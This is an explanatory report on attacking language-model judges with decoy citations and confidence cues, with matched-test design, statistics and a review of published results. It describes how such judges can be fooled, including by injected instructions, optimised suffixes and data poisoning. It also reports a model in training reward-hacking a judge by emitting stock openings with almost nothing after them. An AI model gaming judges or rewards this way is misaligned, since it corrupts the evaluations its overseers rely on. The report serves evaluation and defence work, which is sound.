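# Decoy citations and confidence cues as attacks on language-model judges

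## What a model-based judge does and what an attacker can change

A language-model judge is a language model, or a classifier built on one, that scores, compares, accepts or rejects content. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, check factual claims, screen posts for harm and reward other models during training, mostly because human assessors are slow and expensive. An attacker can sometimes get a better verdict for a wrong answer by changing only how it is presented. One way is to add a decoy citation, which is a reference to a study that nobody carried out. Another is to add a confidence cue, which is wording that states the same answer with more certainty.

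### The parts of a judge

Whoever operates a judge writes an instruction, which sets the criteria and the form of the verdict. The instruction goes to the model together with a question, the content under judgement and, in some set-ups, a reference answer that the operator knows to be correct. The model returns a verdict: a number, a label, or a choice between candidates, often with written reasons. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, put this into one line:

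R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the item or items under judgement. C is the context, which includes the instruction, the criteria, any examples, the question and the reference answer. θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and R is the verdict. Most attacks on judges differ in which of these variables the attacker can change.

Judging is pointwise when X contains one item (this answer gets 7 out of 10) and pairwise when it contains two (the second answer beats the first). The survey adds listwise judging, which ranks more than two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early description of the pointwise and pairwise formats and their drawbacks. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Pointwise scores may miss small differences or shift when the operator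 swaps one judge model for another.

Reference-guided judging adds the correct answer to C and works with either format. Zheng and colleagues tried it on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 the candidate answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the ordinary instruction, in 6 when asked to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference answer. These figures come from only ten questions and a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to the exact error rates of current judges. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems on its own but still marked it wrongly after seeing a wrong solution, which shows that a judge can fail to use relevant knowledge when grading.

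When a judge has no reference answer, its score depends only on the instruction and its own internal model of a good output, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. Citations can sway the judge most on these tasks, because a judge that doesn't know the answer has to rely on other cues.

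Judges do three rather different jobs, and a citation means something different in each.

- **Rating quality.** Good references are part of a good answer, so a judge that rewards them is making no mistake until the reference turns out to be worthless.
- **Checking facts.** The claim is true or it isn't. A reference matters only as evidence, and only if the source exists and supports the claim.
- **Detecting harm.** A safety judge decides whether content is harmful or breaks a stated policy. Dangerous instructions are no less dangerous for having a bibliography, so here a citation should hardly ever affect the verdict.

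### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker writes one item in X but cannot change the instruction, the criteria or the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, call this a content-author attack. Their attacker may edit a submission freely but cannot alter the judge's prompt or parameters, tamper with data in transit, or read the rival answers in a pairwise contest. Encryption and digital signatures do not prevent this attack, because the submission arrives unaltered from someone entitled to submit it.

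Attackers differ in how much they know. Li and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker, who has the judge's prompt and scoring rules and searches for text that maximises the score. The attacker in *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) sees only the judge's feedback on each attempt, and gets 25 attempts in the experiments. An attacker can add a made-up reference on the first try without either kind of access, though feedback would show them whether it had worked.

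Four attackers seem realistic. The first is a leaderboard entrant, whose chatbot answers a public set of questions while a judge scores the answers or compares them with another model's. The entrant can't change the leaderboard's judge but can tune the chatbot to write in whatever style that judge scores highly. The second is the user of a moderated service, whose post must pass a safety judge before anyone sees it. Li and colleagues list content moderation among their settings, along with exams and coding contests.

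An author can hide decoy citations especially easily in a paper sent to an AI reviewer, because papers are expected to have long reference lists. Yang and colleagues tested both AI reviewers and chatbot leaderboards.

The fourth attacker is a model in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more common. If an easy trick scores well, the model will tend to learn it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which the judge gave credit for the stock opening lines of a solution, and the model ended up producing those openings with almost nothing after them. The same process can produce decoy citations if the judge rewards them, even if neither the model nor anyone else intends it.

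This threat model leaves out insiders, such as the operator who sets the judge's system prompt (its standing instructions). In one study that the survey covers, attacks through the system prompt beat attacks through submitted content by 15 percentage points on average. Tests that limit the attacker to what a content author can do are therefore weak evidence of what a dishonest operator could do.

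### Decoy citations and confidence cues

"Decoy citation" is this report's working term for a reference that makes a claim seem more credible without supporting it. Decoy citations come in three forms, which can be illustrated with an answer that wrongly says bats are blind.

1. **An invented source.** The answer cites an article on bat eyesight in a journal that has never existed.
2. **A real but irrelevant source.** The answer cites Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). The paper is real and famous, but it is a philosophy paper about consciousness and has no bearing on how well bats see.
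3. **A real source misdescribed.** The answer says that Nagel tested bats' eyes in that paper and found them blind.

Researchers have built test items of the first two forms. For *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of judges' biases, they had a language model make up plausible book references to fit given sentences. For *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), experimenters instead added genuine, verified references to answers that didn't need them. The judge, GPT-4o mini, often called the references unnecessary and marked the answer down for them, so a decoy citation can lower an attacker's score.

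Some references don't fit neatly into one category. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes references that pair an imaginary title and authors with a working identifier, so the link opens a real but unrelated paper. It seems best to count these as invented because the work they describe does not exist, even though a hurried reader who clicks the link will be reassured.

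Most cases can be classified by asking whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) credits the citation-checking framework CiteTracer with keeping these questions separate. An invented source doesn't exist, while irrelevant and misdescribed sources exist but don't support the claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate question. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built the test set in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* around this distinction, pairing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations. A true claim with a fake reference is still true, so a judge also makes an error if it rejects the claim because it detected the fake.

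A confidence cue is wording in the judged content that signals certainty or doubt without adding evidence. "The kettle holds 1.7 litres" contains no cue. "I am confident that the kettle holds 1.7 litres" contains a strengthener, and "I'm not sure, but I think the kettle holds 1.7 litres" contains a weakener. An honest author's doubt can be informative, so it is reasonable for a judge to give it some weight, but an attacker can easily add either kind of phrase. Confidence cues are separate from the judge's reported confidence, which is the level of certainty it gives for its own verdict.

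Experiments sometimes mix the two manipulations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a language model added invented studies and scholarly language to wrong answers while keeping their core claim, and rewrote the correct answers in casual, hedged language without formatting. This is a tough test of a judge, but if the verdict flips, it is unclear whether the citations, the hedging or the missing formatting caused it.

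Decoy citations are also easy to confuse with the "decoy effect" from psychology, in which an inferior extra option changes the choice between two others. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, give the example of a shopper torn between a basic phone at $300 and a premium one at $600. Adding a mid-range phone at $599 makes the premium phone look like a bargain. Liu and He looked for this effect in credibility ratings of web pages about COVID-19 treatments, and found it across more conditions and topics in language models than in people. Their decoy is a separate item that competes with the others, whereas a decoy citation is part of the item being judged and can work without a third option.

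### How these differ from other attacks on judges

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works, selected 45, and sorted the attacks on judges by when they happen. Some attacks corrupt the judge before anyone uses it. An attacker who poisons the training data changes θ, and in one experiment poisoning 1% of the data tripled the score of the attacker's own model. The survey also puts edits to the judge's rubric, its written scoring criteria, in this category, though in the formula they change C. Subtle rubric edits cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9%, while it still did well on standard benchmarks. A content author can't poison the training data or edit the rubric.

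The remaining attacks are harder to distinguish from decoy citations because they are also part of the submitted content. An injected instruction is a command to the judge, hidden in the submission, to give a high mark. An optimised suffix or phrase is a string, meaningful or not, that a search procedure has found to raise scores. The survey reports average success rates between 89% and 99% for one method that optimises the injected text, against roughly 40% for the best handwritten version. It also describes universal phrases of as few as four words, which researchers found with a small model and then used successfully against larger ones.

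A decoy citation reads like normal prose and contains no instructions to the judge, which affects how to defend against it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates instruction attacks from content attacks and points out that injection filters recognise instruction attacks by their command-like wording. For content attacks, it recommends checking whether a committee of models reaches consistent verdicts. Another common filter measures perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. It catches some optimised phrases, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a well-formed reference to an ordinary-sounding article.

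The survey has no clear place for decoy citations. It classifies *Justice or Prejudice?*, which covers authority bias (the tendency to credit a claim because of its apparent source), under the evaluation of judges, not under attacks. Among the open problems, it lists persuasive language, misleading explanations and stylistic polish as things that a malicious author could exploit. The survey probably has other gaps too, since it included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

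The difference between a bias and an attack is mostly whether someone deliberately exploits the weakness. A judge that favours answers with references is biased, and if every author cites honestly, the result is some noise and unfairness. The bias becomes a means of attack when someone chooses the presentation to move the verdict and leaves the substance alone. Yang and colleagues make this argument about style in general. Their attacker used judges' known preferences, such as for long answers, to search for edits that raised the score while keeping the meaning. The edits succeeded more than 65% of the time and added one to two points on a nine-point scale.

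The 65% success rate counts every attack that raised the score above the original answer's, even slightly. Because the chatbot experiments began with good answers, the figure shows that attacks can inflate scores, not that they can get bad answers accepted. The more useful finding for a tester is that each judge had different weaknesses and attacks tuned to one did not readily transfer to another, so finding no weakness in one judge is poor evidence about another.

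### Why form cannot reveal an invented source

A capable judge can sometimes notice a fake reference, but many fakes look plausible. Ansari studied 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Two of the citations still had obvious placeholders for details such as authors' names, and another named its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe. But Ansari also repeatedly found coherent technical titles that suited the field and belonged to no real paper. Ansari classed 66 of the citations as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

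This is one author's coding of data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. It includes only the fake references that got through review, so we can't use it to estimate what share reviewers catch. Still, those reviewers could have looked the references up, which a judge that sees only text can't do.

Any language model can plausibly fill in the fields of a reference, such as the authors, title, venue, year and perhaps an identifier. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat a citation as real only if a matching scholarly record exists and each field agrees with it, with some tolerance for differences such as a preprint's date. A judge without search can't make this comparison because it has only the citation, not the record. Shi and colleagues note, for instance, that an invented or mismatched identifier can't be caught from surface similarity alone.

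A judge can use its memory in place of a record when a source is famous. Most sources aren't, and failing to remember an obscure article is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. A judge might also "recognise" a fake reference that appeared in its training data. Ansari found one of the fabricated NeurIPS references, word for word, in an early version of an unrelated paper, and suspects that a language model had learned it from there. When a real source is misdescribed, even perfect recall of its bibliographic details doesn't help, because they are all correct. The judge would need the source's contents to detect the problem.

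## Building a matched test and computing its result

A matched pair is two versions of one item that differ only in the cue under test, so any change in the verdict comes from the cue or from chance. A tester can't measure the effect of citations by comparing different answers with and without them, because writers who cite sources may also write better answers. A full test takes seven steps.

1. Choose items with known labels, including right and wrong answers.
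2. Run the judge on the unedited items and record its verdicts.
3. Run it again on the same items to measure noise.
4. Add the cue, and separately each control text, without changing the substance.
5. Have people confirm that the substance is unchanged.
6. Run the judge on the edited items, in both orders if it compares pairs.
7. Compare the verdicts item by item.

### Choosing items and recording clean verdicts

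The labels marking each answer right or wrong should come from an answer key or from qualified people, never from the judge under test. The test set needs right answers as well as wrong ones, because a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score on wrong answers. Including right answers also shows whether a citation helps wrong answers in particular or makes the judge more lenient toward all answers.

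Judges change their verdicts more often on hard items. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta of nine models acting as judges, kept only borderline items. When the researchers took an unfiltered sample from one of their datasets, the rate of changed verdicts was 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points lower under most kinds of pushback. Borderline items are good for finding weaknesses, but a rate measured on them is probably too high for ordinary content.

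The judge should run as it does in real use, with the same model version, instruction and temperature (which controls how random its output is). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change what the test measures. Suppose a judge that replies with a single word has a 55% chance of rejecting some answer at its usual temperature. At temperature zero, it always rejects that answer. A cue that cuts the 55% chance to 45% would then flip the verdict every time, while a cue that cuts another answer's chance of rejection from 95% to 60% would have no visible effect.

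Requiring the judge to return its verdict in a fixed format also helps. In a pilot reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts were unreadable because the judge sometimes ran out of space before reaching one. A required format almost eliminated the problem. Testers should count unreadable verdicts separately, since treating them as rejections would make the judge look stricter than it is.

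### Measuring noise

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same items. An item's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if seven runs prefer one answer and three prefer the other, 21 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 47%. The average flip rate across items ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the benchmark. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40% of pairs disagreed on items where the verdict changed at least once.

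Other studies give similar or higher figures. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts when the researchers repeated a request, added a random string to the system prompt or swapped the order of two arguments. At temperature 1.0, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) each had a flip rate of about 14%. If 10% of verdicts change after someone adds a citation, the changes could reflect a real effect in one judge and only noise in another.

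A single clean rerun gives a rough estimate of noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five. If the service caches replies to identical requests, the clean reruns will look more stable than they should. The edited items are new requests, so caching won't stabilize them in the same way, and the cue's effect will look larger than it is.

### Adding the cue and the controls

The safest way to add a cue is to have a program insert it at a fixed place. A language model that rewrites the whole answer may also correct an error or drop a qualification. *Jagged Judges* avoids even paraphrases because small changes in wording can alter the meaning, especially when the judge applies a detailed policy.

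People who don't know the judge's verdicts then check that both versions make the same claim, that the answer's label still holds, and that the cue adds no new argument. If an edit fails, the tester repairs it or drops both versions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changed only spelling and punctuation and did not check every edited item. Skipping some checks is reasonable for typing errors, but not for citations or expressions of doubt, which can easily change what an answer claims.

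A decoy citation makes an answer longer as well as more scholarly in appearance, so the tester needs a control for length. The control is a neutral sentence of the same length, in the same place, that gives no reason to believe the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed judges two answers from the same model with irrelevant labels attached. With the ordinary instruction, the labels moved 18% to 49% of verdicts towards one side in four of the five judges. Without a neutral control, a tester might credit a citation with an effect that any extra text would have had.

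Three kinds of reference then go into the same slot: a real and relevant one, a real but irrelevant one, and an invented one. A judge that weighs evidence may properly respond to the relevant reference. If it doesn't, it may resist decoys only because it ignores all references. If the invented reference moves verdicts as much as the real but irrelevant one, the judge is not responding to whether a reference exists, and a defence that only checks existence will still let real but irrelevant references through.

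All three need the same format and about the same length, and they need to be sorted by relevance before the test. The references in *Style Outweighs Substance* fitted the general topic of the question but were not always relevant to the answer, so its experiment can't separate the effect of a useful reference from that of a useless one.

In pairwise judging, the tester adds the cue to one answer and then, in a separate run, to the other. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with labels describing each answer's source, and keeps the wording and punctuation identical when the labels swap places. The tester should run each placement with the answers in both orders, because many judges favour an answer for its position. This makes four runs per pair. The tester can average the results from the two orders, or count a win only when the same answer wins in both.

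### Crossing true and false claims with real and invented references

An invented reference can lead the judge to accept a false claim or, if the judge spots the fake, to reject a true one. A two-by-two design detects both errors. Each letter in this table is the share of claims the judge accepts.

| | Real reference | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | a | b |
| False claim | c | d |

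The judge also sees every claim without a reference, which gives two baselines, t₀ for true claims and f₀ for false ones. If the instruction asks only whether the claim is true, a perfect judge has a = b = 100% and c = d = 0%. The difference d − f₀ measures how much an invented reference helps a false claim, and b − t₀ measures how much it helps or hurts a true one. If a is close to b and c is close to d, but all four are above their baselines, the judge is responding to the presence of a reference rather than to whether it is real.

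The interaction, (a − b) − (c − d), measures whether a real reference has a different effect on true claims than on false ones. A real source can support a true claim but can hardly ever support a false one, so the references behind c are nearly always irrelevant or misdescribed. If the references behind a are relevant, relevance changes along with truth, and the interaction can't separate their effects. One solution is to use irrelevant real references for both true and false claims and test relevant ones separately. Khurana and colleagues, who use the two-by-two design with a baseline, filled in the "real" references for their general-knowledge claims with details from other subjects, and they advise caution in interpreting those results.

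### The rates and what they hide

Four rates summarise a matched test. Let t be the correct verdict on an item, y the clean verdict, y′ the verdict from a second run on the unchanged item, and ŷ the verdict after the cue is added. N is the number of items, and #(…) is the number that meet a condition.

Robustness rate: RR = #(ŷ = y) / N

Consistency rate: CR = #(y′ = y) / N

Verdict switch rate: VSR = C2I + I2C, where

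C2I = #(y = t and ŷ ≠ t) / N

I2C = #(y ≠ t and ŷ = t) / N

Attack success rate: ASR = #(t = reject, y = reject, ŷ = accept) / #(t = reject, y = reject)

*Justice or Prejudice?* defined the robustness rate (RR) and consistency rate, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) defined the verdict switch rate (VSR). C2I stands for "correct to incorrect" and I2C for the reverse. Both describe the judge's verdict, not the answer being judged, so a switch from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it counts as I2C. With only two possible verdicts, VSR equals 1 − RR, and I2C − C2I equals the change in the judge's accuracy.

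The robustness rate doesn't show whether changed verdicts got better or worse. Two judges can both score 80%, even though one changed its verdicts by accepting more wrong answers and the other by correcting earlier mistakes. The rate also includes noise, so it means little without the consistency rate. The consistency rate doesn't measure accuracy, so a judge that is consistently wrong can still score well on it.

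The verdict switch rate shows direction if the tester reports its two parts, but a pooled figure still combines right and wrong answers. The attack success rate ignores right answers, and its denominator depends on the judge, which makes comparisons between judges awkward. A lax judge that rejects only the most obvious errors may still reject them under attack, and so look safer than a strict judge that rejects many borderline answers but accepts some of them under attack. If a judge accepts everything, its robustness and consistency rates are both 100%, and its attack success rate is undefined because the denominator is zero.

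Some judges give scores instead of accepting or rejecting. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased scoring judge as one for which E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], where s is the score, x is the item, E is the average, and T is an edit that keeps the facts and logic. But large effects can cancel out in an average. If a citation adds two points to half the answers and takes two from the rest, the average stays the same, so the number of items that cross the pass mark is also worth reporting.

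### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones. The clean judge rejects 160 of the wrong answers, and the tester tracks those 160 through three more runs.

| Version of the 160 rejected answers | Now accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 | 5% | 2.6% to 9.6% |
| With a neutral sentence | 16 | 10% | 6.2% to 15.6% |
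| With a decoy citation | 40 | 25% | 18.9% to 32.2% |

The attack success rate is 25%, but noise alone gives 5%, because the judge initially rejected all of these answers and its verdicts could only change to acceptance. The fairest measure of the citation's own effect is the difference from the neutral-sentence rate, 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 5% as well would count the noise twice, since the neutral-sentence run already includes it.

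The next table covers all 400 answers, before and after the citation.

| | Wrong answers (200) | Right answers (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the clean run | 40 (20%) | 170 (85%) |
| Changed from reject to accept | 40 | 14 |
| Changed from accept to reject | 2 | 4 |
| Accepted with the citation | 78 (39%) | 180 (90%) |

Without the citation, the judge accepts right answers 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Adding the citation cuts this gap to 51 points, so the judge is worse at telling them apart. A tester who looked only at right answers would conclude that citations improve the judge, because its accuracy on them rises by 5 points.

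Over all 400 answers, 60 verdicts change, so the robustness rate is 85% and the verdict switch rate is 15%. C2I is 11% (40 wrong answers newly accepted and 4 right ones newly rejected) and I2C is 4%. Accuracy falls by the difference, from 82.5% to 75.5%. These before-and-after figures include any effect of adding text, so the tester should compute the same gap for the neutral sentence before attributing all 14 points to the citation.

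### Confidence intervals and a paired test

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The intervals in the first table use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about MRI scanners, uses Wilson intervals for all its proportions. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on a normal approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for fewer than a few hundred items. The simpler formula fails most obviously when an attack never succeeds. With no successes on 20 items, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 16%.

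To compare the citation with the neutral sentence, the tester needs to know how the two sets of accepted answers overlap. Suppose 12 of the 160 answers get through with either text, 28 only with the citation, 4 only with the neutral sentence, and 116 with neither. McNemar's test uses only the 32 answers on which the two versions disagree. If the texts were equally effective, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 28 to 4 would be very unlikely. With b and c for the two counts, and m for the smaller of them, the exact probability is

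p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summing over k from 0 to m,

with a maximum of 1. C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c. Here p is about 0.00002. A larger published case shows the same calculation: *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compared two methods that disagreed on 92 questions, split 63 to 29, and obtained p = 0.0005.

For larger counts, a tester can use a shortcut, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) writes as χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). In the example, this gives 23²/32 = 16.5, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. *MRI-Eval* switches from the exact test to the shortcut at 25 disagreements, but the exact test takes so little computation that a tester may as well always use it.

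A significance test doesn't measure how large the effect is, so the difference also needs a confidence interval. Miller recommends calculating it from the item-by-item differences. Each answer gets d = 1 if only the citation succeeded, −1 if only the neutral sentence did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is √(Var(d)/n), which is 3.3 points here. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.5 points, so the 95% interval around the 15-point difference runs from 8.5 to 21.5 points. This also uses a normal approximation, so the endpoints are rough with 160 items.

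Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the margin from 6.5 points to 8.2. Pairing can help more than it does here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models, the paired test typically needed less than half as many items as the unpaired calculation.

Pairing requires the tester to keep the verdict on each item, not just the totals, because the significance of a difference depends on how much the two sets of flipped verdicts overlap. In the example, noise flipped 8 verdicts and the neutral sentence flipped 16. The p-value is 0.008 if the 16 include all of the 8, but 0.15 if the two sets have no answers in common.

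These calculations assume that the items are independent, which fails if many answers respond to the same question or if one answer appears with ten different fake references. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The fix is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (d − d̄))²)

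Here d̄ is the average difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same idea to a stress test of safety judges, grouping results by item.

A tester who runs the judge five times on each of 160 answers should average the five runs for each answer before computing the result, because the 800 runs are not independent. Averaging also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison on 164 questions can detect a difference of about 8 points with one run each, and of 2 to 4 points with enough averaging.

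Someone who tries many cues on many judges will eventually get a significant result by luck. *LLMAdBench* corrects for this with Holm's procedure. With ten comparisons, the tester multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the tester raises it to match.

### Common faults

Statistical analysis can't correct for a badly built pair, and a common fault is a cue that changes the claim's meaning. "Bats are blind" is false, but "some bats may be blind" is probably true, so a judge that accepts only the second sentence is right. A proper weakener leaves the claim unchanged, as in "I'm not sure, but I think bats are blind". Expressions of doubt are particularly prone to this mistake because the same words can express the author's uncertainty or narrow the claim.

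Another fault is using the same model to write the cues and judge them. *Justice or Prejudice?* found that most of its judges scored their own answers above those of other models, even without names attached. If a decoy citation raises the score, the cause may be the prose rather than the apparent authority. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used GPT-4o to insert expressions of certainty and doubt, and also as one of the judges. People checked the edits, which guards against changes of meaning but not against a model's preference for its own style. It would be better to have a different model, or several, write the cues.

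Some tests use a second language model to grade the results. Without search, this grader can't tell whether a source exists, and the citation under test may sway it too. Khurana and colleagues reduced the problem by giving their grader the correct labels and details of the sources, but they still list its inability to verify sources as a limitation. When the judge only accepts or rejects, a program can replace the grader by comparing the verdict with the label. The tester already knows which references are fake, having invented them.

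If a pairwise test adds a cue to the wrong answer and also makes the right answer worse, a changed verdict could come from either change or from the two combined. To separate these causes, the tester has to change each answer alone and then both together. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* does this by giving each answer a strengthener, a weakener or neither, and testing all nine combinations.

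## Testing with invented and irrelevant references

Published tests of decoy citations have found effects in different directions, but the results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different models, instructions and kinds of reference, and the largest didn't test judges. In a 2024 experiment, invented references changed between 13.5% and 33.8% of judges' verdicts. In another that year, adding references cut a chatbot's score roughly in half. In a much larger test in 2026, invented references made all seven models worse at handling true claims but made three of them better at handling false ones.

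### Invented references in paired answers

*Justice or Prejudice?* measured twelve biases with a framework called CALM. In the test for authority bias, six judges compared 150 pairs of answers, first as written and then with an invented reference added. The pairs came from public preference datasets, which label one answer to each question as better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the references in three formats: a book, a quotation from a famous person and a web address.

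The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The robustness rate is the average across the three formats, and the gap is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Consistency rate | Robustness rate | Gap | Book | Quotation | Web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
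| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts when references were added, but it changed almost as many when nothing was added, so its robustness rate alone overstates the effect of the references. GPT-4o's robustness rate was only six points lower, but the gap between its results with and without references was almost fourteen times as large as GPT-4-Turbo's, because GPT-4o was much more stable on unedited pairs.

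The gaps are approximate. The consistency rates come from a larger set of 439 pairs, and if the 150 pairs in the authority test were more evenly matched than the rest, the judges would have changed more verdicts on them anyway. The gaps for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be due to chance, while the other four are probably real, based on a rough calculation that treats the two sets as independent samples. The experiment also had no neutral sentence as a control, so part of each gap may come from adding any text at all.

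It is also unclear how often the references helped the answers they were added to. In the study's illustrations, the invented reference goes on the worse answer. But the judges often disagreed with the labels about which answer was worse, choosing the labelled winner only 56% to 74.5% of the time even when instructed to reason step by step. If a judge first chose the worse answer and switched to the other after the reference was added, the reference hurt the answer it was attached to. The robustness rate doesn't measure the direction of such changes.

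The researchers call authority bias "explicit", meaning that judges openly gave the citations as a reason for their preference. Their printed example is weak evidence of this. GPT-3.5 compared two answers about extreme poverty and switched its preference to one of them after an invented web address was added to it. Its explanation cited that answer's use of World Bank statistics, but those were there before the address was added. Both answers also said, correctly, that extreme poverty had fallen, so the fake reference changed which answer won without getting a false claim accepted.

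### References that lowered the score

*Style Outweighs Substance* tried to exploit authority bias to raise a model's score. It built on earlier work that, as the paper describes it, found that judges accept references as evidence of quality whether or not they are relevant. The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4o mini, compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model.

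They tried two ways of adding references. In one, they sorted the questions into eleven broad subjects, such as programming or cybersecurity, and gathered references for each subject from academic papers, official documentation and tutorials. They added these references, which they say they verified, to the end of the answers.

For the other test, the researchers collected GPT-4's answers to the questions, chose five to seven references to suit each answer, and spread them through the text in Modern Language Association style. The paper doesn't make clear whether these references were real. The researchers say they "curated" them, which suggests real sources, but they don't say they verified them.

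Both attempts lowered the score, by 49% with references at the end and by 48% with references throughout. These are relative losses, so a score of 20 would fall to about 10. The judge's responses often described the references as unnecessary.

For comparison, when the researchers changed an important fact in each of another model's answers, the same judge lowered the score by only 13%. A reference list may therefore have lowered the score more than a factual error did, though the two experiments used different models' answers. Length alone probably doesn't explain the loss. Shortening the other model's answers as far as possible lowered its score by 63%, so the judge did not generally score short answers higher. Adding a neutral paragraph as long as the reference list would have been a better test of the effect of length.

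These results contradict those in *Justice or Prejudice?* less directly than they might seem to. *Justice or Prejudice?* added a single invented reference, while *Style Outweighs Substance* added several references, which were real in at least one of its two tests. Neither of those tests can show whether GPT-4o mini would have noticed an invented source.

### Models that answer instead of judging

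In the largest experiments on invented references, models responded to claims and were not asked to score or compare anything. The results are most relevant to judges that check facts, because those judges also receive a claim and must decide whether to believe it. They are less relevant to judges that rate quality or compare answers.

An early example is FalseCite, a dataset of 82,000 false claims. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used it to test three models in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*. A program attributed each claim to a source by combining a stock phrase with a name, such as that of a medical journal or news site. It picked the source at random in one version and by how well its topic matched the claim in another. The table shows how often a grader marked the models' responses as containing false content.

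| Model | No source | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest error rate without a source and by far the largest increase with one. The same model marked answers down for their references in *Style Outweighs Substance*. A model can apparently go along with a false claim because of its source and also penalise a reference list when grading an answer. This is a good reason not to predict how a model will judge from how it answers questions.

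The size of the increase is uncertain because the grader was a language model, GPT-4.1, without internet access. It scored only 75.2% on a standard test of spotting false content. Mao and colleagues told it to assess the claim when it couldn't verify the source, but they also show a case where it marked a response as false because the source was implausible. Random sources are more often implausible, so the grader may have inflated the error rates for them.

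FalseCite has no true claims, so it can't show whether a source makes a model more trusting or just less accurate. Khurana and colleagues included both true and false claims in AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that uses the two-by-two design described earlier. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Three models responded to the whole set and four to a balanced sample of about 15,000 prompts. The next table gives the error rate on true claims with an invented reference, the increase over the rate without one, and the direction of the effect on false claims.

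| Model | Errors on true claims | Increase (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fell |
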